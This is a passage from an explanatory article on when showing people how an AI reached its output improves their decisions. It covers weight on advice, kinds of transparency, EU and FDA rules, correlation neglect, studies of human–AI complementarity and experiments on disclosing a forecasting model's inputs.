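# When showing people how an AI reached its answer improves their decisions, and when it does not

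## What can be shown to users, and what counts as relying on an AI well

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees an AI system's output and then makes the decision, and can follow, adjust or reject the output. Radiologists work this way with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, lenders with credit scores, and retailers with sales forecasts. The display can also include the data behind the output, the system's track record or its reasons. The usual hope is that people who understand an output better will use it better. Experiments have found that this is true for some displays and some users, but that for others the added information has no effect or makes decisions worse.

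### A forecast of 100 bottles

The manager of a homeware shop has to order water bottles for next week. A forecasting model predicts that the shop will sell 100, but she saw a video of the bottle spreading online over the weekend and would guess 160. She can't tell from the forecast alone whether the model uses data on online interest. If it does, the 100 already includes the trend, and she would count it twice by ordering more. If the model uses only past sales, she should probably order well above 100.

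The 100 is a prediction, an estimate of something nobody in the shop knows yet. It becomes advice once the manager sees it and may use it in her decision. Her knowledge of the video is private information if it helps predict sales and the model does not take it into account. It can be private even if millions of people have watched the video, because the term refers to what the person knows and the model does not use. A hunch that does not predict sales is not private information, even if she feels sure of it.

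Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's advice. It is behaviour, which can be observed in the decision itself, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A rise in trust scores therefore does not show whether a display affects people's decisions.

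People over-rely on advice when they follow it but should have rejected or adjusted it, and under-rely when they reject or discount it but should have followed it. Raees and Papangelis decide what people should have done by whether the advice was correct, so accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. That works for a yes-or-no question with a known answer. It works less well for a sales forecast, which is almost never exactly right, so the user has to decide how far to adjust their own estimate towards it. This definition also judges each decision by its outcome. Suppose a model is right nine times in ten, and a user with no private information, who would do worse unaided, follows it every time. When the model is wrong, she is counted as over-relying, although she had no means of spotting the error and following the model was her best policy.

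Calibrated reliance is a better target because it concerns the pattern across cases. A person with calibrated reliance follows the AI more where it is more likely to be right than she is, and less where it is not. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses a broader definition. It counts bias and a lack of accountability as possible reasons to hold back, and treats some refusals to use an AI as matters of principle rather than mistakes. The narrower definition is easier to test, and most of what follows concerns the accuracy of decisions.

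Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. It is possible in the bottle case because the model draws on more sales records than the manager could go through, while she has seen the video. But calibrated reliance does not guarantee complementarity. If the model is better in every case and the person has nothing to add, she can at best match it.

### Weight on advice

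Many experiments use what psychologists call a judge-advisor system, in which one party gives advice and the other makes the decision. In the common sequential version, the person gives a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. (Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure and four showed the advice from the start, some doing both.) For numerical estimates, a standard measure of reliance is then the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

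weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the manager's first estimate is 160 bottles, the forecast is 100, and she settles on 145, her weight on advice is (145 − 160) / (100 − 160) = −15 / −60 = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the forecast. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is below 0 if she moves away from the forecast and above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined when her first estimate equals the forecast, and when the two are very close, a change of one or two bottles can change the weight greatly.

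Researchers often report the average weight people give a model's predictions across many decisions. A higher average does not always mean better decisions, even when the model is more accurate than the people using it. In an invented example, the manager orders ten products. Eight are ordinary products that will each sell 100 units. The model predicts 100 for each, and her own first estimate is 130. The other two are trending online and will each sell 160. The model again predicts 100, and her first estimate is 160. One manager in this position gives the forecast a weight of 0.8 for every product. Another gives it a weight of 1 for the ordinary products and 0 for the trending ones.

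| Who decides | Error on each ordinary product | Error on each trending product | Average error over the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager without the model | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Model without the manager | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Manager with a weight of 0.8 throughout | 6 | 48 | 14.4 |
| Manager with a weight of 1 or 0, by product | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both managers have an average weight of 0.8, but only the second achieves complementarity. The first does better than her own unaided guesses but worse than the model alone. Raising her weight further would reduce her average error, but only to 12, at a weight of 1, where the shop gains nothing from having her check the forecast. Using the same weight whether or not she has useful private information is called naive advice weighting.

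The example favors the model more than real data would. When a person's errors and a model's errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, they partly cancel, so combining the two answers with a constant weight can sometimes be more accurate than either alone. Even then, the average weight doesn't show whether a manager responds to each case. To find out, an experimenter has to compare the weight in cases where the manager has something to add with the weight in cases where she does not.

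Simpler measures, such as how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, have the same problem. A person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer unaided. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching from their review, because these figures do not show whether people accepted the right advice. They also argue that someone who always follows a highly accurate system is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. That seems too strict. If the person has no private information and the system is better than she is in every kind of case, always following it is calibrated reliance. But an experimenter cannot infer that reliance is calibrated from a high rate of following alone. Irlenbusch makes the general point that use and acceptance have to be compared with evidence of how trustworthy the system is.

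### Kinds of transparency

Transparency covers anything that a user sees about the model beyond its prediction. Seven kinds recur in displays, and for the bottle forecast they might look like this:

- Inputs used: "This forecast takes into account past sales, price, season and weather." Telling users which variables the model takes into account is input disclosure, or feature transparency in some studies. It lets the manager work out what the model leaves out.
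- Training data: "We built this model on three years of sales from 40 city-centre shops." She can ask whether her own shop resembles those.
- Past accuracy: "Last year the forecast came within 15 units of actual sales in eight weeks out of ten." This tells her how good the model usually is.
- Confidence in this case: "There is an 80% chance that sales will fall between 90 and 110." This concerns next week's bottles and not the model's general record.
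- Explanation of this output: "Cool weather lowered the forecast by 12 units." An explanation is an account of why the model gave one particular output, often a list of the inputs that weighed most.
- Written reasoning: a paragraph from a language model which argues that demand for bottles drops in autumn and that last year's promotion will not recur. The model may produce such text before its answer or after it, and the text sets out steps or grounds for the answer.
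- Checkable evidence: a link to the sales records of three similar products, which she can open and compare with what the system reports about them.

These answer different questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another. The manager needs to find out whether the forecast already includes the online trend. She can learn this from a complete list of inputs, but not from the range of 90 to 110, which the model calculates from the same sales, price, season and weather data. Even if the range is well founded for ordinary weeks, she might see how narrow it is and decide not to adjust for the trend, the one thing she could have added. Learning that cool weather lowered the forecast doesn't help much either, since online interest might have played a small part or none. A newly hired manager with no private information mainly needs to know whether the model is more accurate than her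 own guess, and its past accuracy is far more direct evidence of that than a list of variables.

Asking whether transparency works makes little sense without naming the kind. Irlenbusch treats transparency as a problem of information design, in which more information is not necessarily better and improves calibration only when it helps people do something specific, such as tell a reliable system from an unreliable one or compare the AI's judgment with their own. Raees and Papangelis sorted the studies they reviewed by how the tested interventions affected appropriate reliance, and counted seven with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. The interventions were of several kinds, so these counts don't show whether any particular display works. The evidence also comes mostly from novices, whom 20 of the 22 studies recruited, and seven studies used a simulated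 AI. Still, the results give little support to the assumption that showing more can do no harm.

### Rules that rest on transparency

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems nonetheless rely on users being able to interpret an output or review its basis. Under the AI Act, these systems include AI for recruitment and credit scoring but not a shop's sales forecast. Providers must make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*). The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where applicable or appropriate, they must also cover the input data, the training data and the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. Providers must also enable the people overseeing the system, as far as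 is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. For these products, the Commission may also limit specific requirements, including these two articles, where the product law gives equal protection. A system already on the market before its date generally falls under the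 rules only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

In the United States, whether some medical software counts as a regulated device depends partly on transparency. A 2016 statute exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version of 6 January, explains how the agency interprets the statute. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the 6 January version, notes that the statutory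 framework has not changed.

The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method and the data in plain language, report the validation results, and flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. It expects clinicians to combine a recommendation with private information, meaning other things they are aware of. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion however much information it displays, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The guidance also tells developers to put the most relevant information first to avoid overload.

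Both sets of rules specify what users should receive or be able to do. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a provider to measure whether people make better decisions with the information than without it, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. A firm could supply every item on these lists, and its users could still rely on the system too much or too little. The American rules may also change again. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

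## Finding out whether the person knows something the model does not

The FDA expects clinicians to combine a recommendation with other things they know, but what they know may not improve it. It is worth checking whether it does before choosing a display. If the person has nothing to add, a good display gets her to follow the model, and the organisation could let the model decide without her unless law or accountability calls for a human decision. If she does have something to add, the display has to help her tell when to use it.

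### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theory values information by the loss it could prevent. A loss is a score for how badly a decision turns out, such as the squared difference between the bottles ordered and the bottles customers wanted. Someone who knows nothing particular about the week can only make the best fixed decision, with an expected loss of L₀. The value of a signal S, meaning anything she might observe, is the expected loss it removes when she uses it as well as possible:

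v(S) = L₀ − (lowest expected loss achievable with S)

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write H for what the human knows and A for the AI's output. The marginal value of the AI is what its output could add to her knowledge:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

Swapping the letters gives v(H|A) = v(A,H) − v(A), which is what she could add to the model.

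Suppose the shop sells 100 bottles a week, plus 60 if a video is spreading and 20 if there is a discount, and that each happens in half of all weeks, independently. Knowing about the video reduces the expected squared error of a forecast by 900, and knowing about the discount reduces it by 100. If the manager knows only about the video and the model uses only the discount, v(A|H) is 100 and v(H|A) is 900. If the model is then given data on online interest, so that it covers both, v(A|H) stays at 100 because the model still tells her about the discount. But v(H|A) falls to zero, and any change she makes to the forecast can only increase the expected error.

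Two signals together can also be worth far more than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, perhaps too little to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. An AI's accuracy when used alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it could help a particular person.

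Extra information cannot raise an ideal decision-maker's expected loss, because she can always ignore it and decide as she would have without it. The statistician David Blackwell showed more generally in 1951 that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the other amounts to a garbled copy of it. The manager's own knowledge is such a copy of her knowledge and the forecast combined. The result assumes that she knows how reliable each source is and how the two are related, which real people usually don't know.

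### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues split the benefit of AI assistance into two parts:

benefit = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

When decisions are scored by squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's decision and the decision an ideal user would make with the same information. Assistance makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

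To find out when that happens, they model both parties as averaging pieces of evidence from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the forecast rests on ten pieces of evidence and the manager has six of them, λ is 0.6. They then assume that she makes a mistake called correlation neglect, treating her own estimate and the AI's as independent even though the two share evidence. When a jump in last month's sales has raised both estimates, she takes their agreement as confirmation, counts the jump twice and orders too much.

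The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Write b for the precision of background knowledge (what the shop usually sells), h for the manager's evidence, a for the AI's, and T for the sum of the three. She weights each source by its precision, which would be ideal if they were independent. Her expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λa/T²

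The first term is the error she would have with independent sources, and the second is the cost of overlap.

In an invented example, weekly sales vary around their usual level with a variance of 100. We treat that variance as one unit, so b is 1, and assume that the manager's evidence and the model's each have a precision of 1. Either alone has an expected squared error of 100/2 = 50. With an overlap of 0.6, an ideal user of both estimates would reduce this to 44.4, so the marginal value is 5.6. A manager who neglects the overlap gets 46.7, so her penalty is 2.2 and she still gains 3.3 from the forecast (after rounding). With an overlap of 0.8, the marginal value falls to 2.6 and the penalty rises to 3.7. Her error is then 51.1, which is worse than the 50 she would get without the forecast.

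The table extends the example to weaker and stronger models. The manager alone always has an error of 50.

| Precision of the model | Model alone | Manager with model, overlap 0.25 | Overlap 0.6 | Overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83.3 | 47.5 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 38.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| 1.25 | 44.4 | 36.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |

When overlap is below 0.5, even a weak model helps the manager, and the two together beat either alone until the model becomes much more precise than she is (about 2.6 in this example). After that, the model does better without her. In the middle range, from 0.5 to 1/2 + h/(2(b + h)), which is 0.75 here, a weak model makes her decisions worse. With a somewhat better model, the two together beat either alone, and a still better model should decide alone. Above that range, the assisted manager is never the best choice, so the shop should use either her unaided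 judgement or the model, whichever is more precise.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI will eventually do better alone if it keeps improving and people keep neglecting overlap. That seems too strong, even within their own model. They assume that the AI can't get some of the evidence, which limits its precision. If that limit is below the precision it needs to do better alone, it never will, however well it uses the evidence it can get. They also leave measuring overlap in real domains to future work, so nobody can yet look up which column of the table a shop or a clinic belongs in. People can also misuse advice in ways other than correlation neglect. Those who are overconfident in their own information give the model too little weight, which calls for a different remedy.

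### A test on past cases

An organisation can often check whether its people know something the model leaves out without running an experiment. It needs records of past cases that include the model's output, the judgement the person made before seeing that output, and the outcome. It can then test whether the person's judgement helps predict the outcome once the model's output is accounted for. Comparing the person's accuracy with the model's does not show this, because a person can be much less accurate than the model and still have useful information that it lacks.

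*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) found this among emergency doctors treating 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals assess these patients with a risk score built from nine inputs, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The score omits some relevant facts, including whether the patient takes blood thinners. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return after an initial discharge. Their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and identified 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

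To test whether the doctors knew something beyond the model's nine inputs, Alur and colleagues paired patients with identical values on all nine and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the decisions reflected only those inputs plus noise, swapping should remove about as many errors as it adds. Among 1,000 pairs, a swap would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in 2. Chance would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a thousand times. So the doctors were using information that no algorithm could extract from the nine inputs.

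The test shows that the information exists, but gives a much poorer indication of its value. Most of the 1,000 swaps changed nothing. A simpler alternative, which Alur and colleagues also mention, is to fit two predictions of the outcome, one with the person's judgement and one without, and compare them on cases not used to fit either. The improvement from including the judgement is a rough estimate of v(H|A).

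Some care is needed with the data:

- The person must have recorded her judgement before seeing the output, or the judgement will partly be a copy of it.
- Her decision should not change the outcome that the test uses. If the manager orders 100 bottles and they sell out, the records will show 100 sales even if customers wanted 160.
- It matters whether the test accounts for the model's output or for all its inputs. If the judgement adds to the output but not to the inputs, the model is making poor use of its data, and retraining it may be better than asking a person to correct it.

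An average over all cases can also hide where a person is useful. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that every available algorithm treats as alike, and test whether human judgement can distinguish between the cases within a group. They compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. On average, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But among the 148 patients (29.6% of the sample) for whom all eight algorithms gave a positive result, the radiologists' answers were more closely related to the truth than any algorithm's.

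The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist cleared 18 of the 42 false alarms but missed 17 real cases, so letting her decide all 148 cases would have raised the number of correct answers only from 106 to 107. Her judgement is informative, but to gain much from it, the hospital would have to combine it with the algorithms' record or care more about false alarms than missed cases. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they could add only a different reading of the same image. A doctor who had also examined the patient might add more.

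Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate how much people and an AI each contribute. They reanalysed judgements from 5,524 people on whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions reached only about 30%, so they did not use most of what the AI offered.

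They also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. Two models were almost equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. That model had more to add to people's own judgment, and it reduced their errors slightly more, by 6.24 percentage points compared with 5.96. The reported averages imply that, if the groups were of similar size, the whole advantage came from participants who also saw a display marking where the model had information people tended to lack. For the others, the model with less to add helped slightly more, so people can easily miss the useful information a model offers.

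### Whether the errors differ enough

If the test shows that the person adds information, she and the model together may do better than either would alone. That depends on where each makes mistakes and how she chooses between their answers.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into kinds, such as types of patient, and assume that for each kind the combined error lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. Complementarity is then impossible under any of these conditions:

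- Both the person's error and the algorithm's are the same for every kind of case.
- One of them is at least as good as the other for every kind of case.
- The person gives her own judgement the same weight throughout.

When the algorithm is better on average, the person and the algorithm can achieve complementarity, meaning that together they outperform either alone, only if she gives her own judgement more weight where the algorithm is unusually weak relative to her. The covariance between that weight and the algorithm's relative weakness has to exceed her average weight multiplied by the gap between her average error and the algorithm's.

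In an example from Donahue and colleagues, doctors grade the severity of a disease with an average error of 0.75 grades, and an algorithm has an average error of 0.5. Suppose the doctors' errors on two equally common types of patient are 1 and 0.5, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. If the doctors give their own judgment a weight of 0.25 on the first type and 0.75 on the second, the combined average error is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. With the same averages but more uneven errors (1.15 and 0.35 for the doctors, 0.2 and 0.8 for the algorithm), the combined error falls to 0.45, even though the doctors rely on the algorithm exactly as before. The second type of patient still does worse than with a doctor alone, with an error of 0.46 instead of 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, complementarity always leaves at least one type of case no better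 off than with the person alone.

The condition on constant weights assumes that the combined error stays between the two individual errors, so opposite errors cannot cancel. The table above does not make this assumption, which is why a manager with fixed weights sometimes does better there than she or the model would alone. The assumption is reasonable when the person ends up adopting one of two answers, but too strict for numerical forecasts.

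In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) examine when a person and an AI make better yes-or-no decisions together than either does alone, which they call complementarity. If the person never departs from an answer that she and the AI share, complementarity requires that she be right more often than wrong both when she keeps her own answer against the AI's and when she switches to the AI's. They checked seven clinical datasets, five with simulated AI, and found complementarity in three.

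In a study of knee scans, radiologists had useful knowledge but could not tell when to rely on it over the AI's answer. In 223 cases the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the radiologists kept their correct answer in 202 of them. But they also kept their own answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. With the AI's help they were correct 77% of the time, compared with 76% unaided and 80% for the AI alone.

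All of this requires data on outcomes. A scientist who asks a language model which experiments will succeed can easily collect thousands of predictions, but may have almost no results to check them against. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker in this position. She knows how good her own estimates are and how closely the AI's resemble them, but not how closely the AI's follow the truth. If she knew that too, she could use any information in the AI's estimates that her own lacked. Without it, she can look for a rule that does better than her own judgement at every level of AI quality she considers possible.

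Such a rule exists if she can count on some positive relation between the AI's estimates and the truth, and if the AI's errors do not tend to go in the same direction as hers. If they do, the requirement is stricter. For squared error, the largest possible covariance between the two sets of errors must be smaller than the guaranteed covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, multiplied by the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise. She therefore has to believe that the AI's estimates are fairly accurate or that her own are fairly noisy.

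Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The first figure is probably high partly because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors differ more from people's. Only one, which asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, made a correlation negative. Combining those forecasts with the human ones gave about 6% less squared error than the best use of the human forecasts alone. Newer models may behave differently, but these results give no reason to assume that a more capable model will make different mistakes from its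 users.

### What experiments find on average

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, with 370 effect sizes, covering research up to mid-2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a later review, reports an effect of +0.46 where the human was better alone and −0.54 where the AI was. The clinical datasets of Campagner and colleagues follow the same pattern. The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in all three datasets that showed complementarity, and less accurate in the other four.

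Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but the results for generative AI are similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and select newer studies and extract their results, and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only the 171 effect sizes for which the experimenters had also tested the AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, but their results agree with those from their earlier, largely separate set of studies, which makes a large error less likely.

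An organisation can't use either average to predict how its own staff will do, because results vary enormously between experiments and the tasks range from diagnosis to creative writing. People may also have something to add even when the combination falls short of the better party, as the emergency doctors and the knee radiologists did. The benchmark itself has limits. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity can be established only after the outcomes are known, that two poor forecasters can achieve it by doing less badly together than either does alone, and that it ignores the time and effort the gain takes. For example, if a manager spends an hour a week improving a shop's forecast by one bottle, the shop has achieved complementarity, but the gain is probably not worth her time.

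*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the 2024 data and reaches a more encouraging result. It finds better combined performance in studies that gave people both feedback on outcomes and explanations from the AI. The studies differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish a cause. But it is plausible that feedback helps, because someone who never learns how her past overrides turned out has little chance of discovering which were worth making.

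## Telling people which inputs the model uses

Staff who screen calls to child-maltreatment hotlines hear the caller, while the model that scores the risk uses administrative records, so the staff should sometimes be able to improve on the score. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports that the call screeners interviewed were unsure which information the model had and wanted the software to make this clearer. Telling them which inputs the model uses would do that, and may take only a sentence on the screen.

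*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025, *Management Science*) provides the main evidence that telling people which inputs a model uses can improve their decisions. It reports three experiments on demand forecasting and begins with a hypothesis about what people do when they have both an algorithm's forecast and their own.

### Averaging with a fixed weight

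Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that people tend to average the two forecasts:

final estimate = λ × AI's estimate + (1 − λ) × own estimate

Here λ is the weight on advice, which in naive advice weighting is the same in every case.

Suppose that demand for a product depends on two inputs, A and B:

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B

The algorithm uses only A and predicts 131 + 1.6A, so for a product with A = 50 it predicts 211 whatever the value of B. The person sees both A and B but does not know the formula, so she may misjudge how much each one matters.

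If B is 100, the best answer is 286. The person's own guess is 260, and giving the algorithm a weight (λ) of 0.3 moves her to 245, so she would have done better to ignore the algorithm. If B is 4, the best answer is 214. Her own guess is 195, and the same λ moves her to 200, so she would have done better to copy the algorithm. Because she gives the algorithm the same weight whatever B is, she relies on it too much when B matters and too little when B hardly matters.

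Varying the weight from product to product would not fully solve her problem, because an average always lies between the two estimates and the best answers here are higher than both. When B is 100, the estimates are 260 and 211 and the best answer is 286, so she would need a λ of −0.53 to reach it. When B is 4, the estimates are 195 and 211 and the best answer is 214, which would need a λ of 1.19.

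A better method is to start from the algorithm's estimate of 211 and adjust only for B, adding 75 when B is 100 and 3 when B is 4. Averaging is worse because her full estimate combines her view of B, which the algorithm lacks, with her view of A, which the algorithm already handles better than she does. When B is 4, B is a reason to go 3 above the algorithm, but averaging puts her 11 below it, entirely because she misjudges the rest of the formula.

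| Method | Estimate when B = 100 | Estimate when B = 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 211 | 211 | 39 |
| Person alone | 260 | 195 | 22.5 |
| Average with λ = 0.3 | 245 | 200 | 27.5 |
| Whichever of the two estimates is closer | 260 | 211 | 14.5 |
| 211 plus 0.5 for each unit of B | 261 | 213 | 13 |
| 211 plus 0.75 for each unit of B | 286 | 214 | 0 |

The person does not have to know that each unit of B adds 0.75. If she thinks it adds 0.5, she still does better than someone who could always tell which of the two estimates was closer. Adjusting for B improves on the algorithm's forecast as long as she adjusts in the right direction and by less than twice the right amount.

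No fixed weight works well for both products. If she has many products like these two and uses one weight from 0 to 1 for all of them, the best weight is 0 when fewer than about three-quarters of them have the low value of B, and 1 when more do.

### One sentence about the input

In the first experiment, 359 people across three conditions predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the expected bias towards a constant weight and estimated that it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

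People can reason well and still use a fairly constant weight, though. Someone who does not know whether the algorithm uses B, like the bottle manager, cannot safely adjust for it. Suppose she knows how much B adds to demand but thinks the forecast of 211 is equally likely to include or omit it. When B is 100, demand is then either 211 or 286, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the midpoint, 248.5, which is close to the 245 she reached by averaging. She might work out that the algorithm ignores B, but she would have to compare several products to see that its forecasts do not change with B.

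If ignorance of this kind is part of the problem, telling people which input the algorithm uses should help. The second experiment tested this on 521 people. A sentence that named the input, without revealing how the algorithm turned it into a prediction, reduced prediction error by 25%. A sentence about the size of the algorithm's training data did not reduce error significantly.

The difference makes sense if the problem is that people give the algorithm the same weight for every product. Knowing the name of the input gives someone a reason to treat a product with a B of 100 differently from one with a B of 4. The size of the training data can affect how good the algorithm is in general, so knowing it might lead her to rely on the algorithm more or less overall. But it gives her no reason to vary that reliance between products, because it is the same for all of them.

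The regression results from the second experiment show the same pattern in people's reliance. They imply these median weights on the algorithm:

| Algorithm's prediction | Without input disclosure | With input disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly optimal | about 0.37 | about 0.45 |
| Poor | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Disclosure tripled the gap between the two rows, from 0.09 to 0.27. But if both kinds of prediction were equally common, the average of the two medians would have fallen only from 0.325 to 0.315, and an experimenter who looked only at average reliance could have concluded that disclosure had no effect.

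When the algorithm's prediction was nearly optimal, people should have adopted it almost entirely. Even with disclosure, the median person moved less than halfway towards it. With the weights from the right-hand column, the person in the worked example would predict 202 where the best answer is 214, and 251 where the best answer is 286.

So ignorance about the inputs explains only part of the error. Some people probably kept averaging out of habit. Others may have doubted that the algorithm used its input well, since they had read what the input was but not whether the result was accurate. The weights alone can't distinguish these explanations, which matters because people who doubt the algorithm need evidence of its accuracy, while those who average out of habit need a different procedure.

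In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to move people away from weighting the two forecasts and toward using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. The intervention reduced prediction error by 34%. The 25% and 34% reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them doesn't measure what the intervention adds to disclosure. Still, the result supports the view that averaging itself makes predictions worse.

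In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared two questions that an organisation can ask someone who has information that an algorithm lacks. It can ask for a direct forecast, or only for how much the algorithm's prediction should be adjusted to account for that information. They proved that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions if people make random errors, because a direct forecast also contains the errors people make with information the algorithm already has.

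A perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well with either question. Asking for an adjustment helps more when people make larger random errors in handling the shared information, and less when they make larger random errors in handling their private information, since those errors affect the adjustment too. Experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supported these predictions.

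But a person can answer the adjustment question well only if she knows what the algorithm leaves out.

### How much to adjust

A person who knows that a model does not use some input must still work out how much to adjust its forecast. In the worked example this is simple because the algorithm's 211 is the right forecast when B is zero, so the person can adjust for the whole of B. Real models, however, usually learn from past outcomes that the missing input also affected.

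In the earlier shop example, a spreading video adds 60 bottles to weekly sales of 100 and a discount adds 20. Each happens in half of all weeks. A model that uses only the discount will predict 130 for a week without a discount, because videos add an average of 30 bottles a week. If a video is spreading, the shop will sell 160, so the manager should add 30 to the forecast. If she adds the full 60, she gets 190, which is off by 30, the same error as if she had left the forecast alone. In a week without a video she should subtract 30, which is easy to forget because there is no video to remind her.

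The rule for a linear case like this one is:

adjustment = effect of one unit of the missing input × (its actual value − the value to expect given the model's inputs)

The last part of the rule matters most when the missing input is related to the inputs the model has. Suppose that in the formula with A and B, B averages 0.8 times A. A model that learns from A alone will then pick up much of B's effect, and its best formula becomes 131 + 2.2A. For A = 50 it predicts 241. If B is 40, the average for that value of A, demand is also 241 and the forecast needs no adjustment. A person who adds 0.75 for every unit of B gets 271, which is 30 too high.

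Her mistake is a form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe, and telling people which inputs a model uses can encourage it. She has read that the model does not use B, which is true, and concludes that the forecast does not reflect B's effect at all. A list of inputs that omits online interest could mislead the bottle manager in the same way. If the video began spreading ten days ago, it has already raised last week's sales, which the model does use. It would help her to know the date of the latest sales in the data as well as the names of the variables.

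### Reminders of what the model cannot observe

Holstein and colleagues studied the opposite disclosure, telling people which inputs the model lacked. They recruited 664 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and social media, including groups for home buyers and property investors. Participants predicted the sale prices of 24 houses in a dataset from Ames, Iowa. For each house, they saw eight facts and a price predicted by a model that used only five of those facts.

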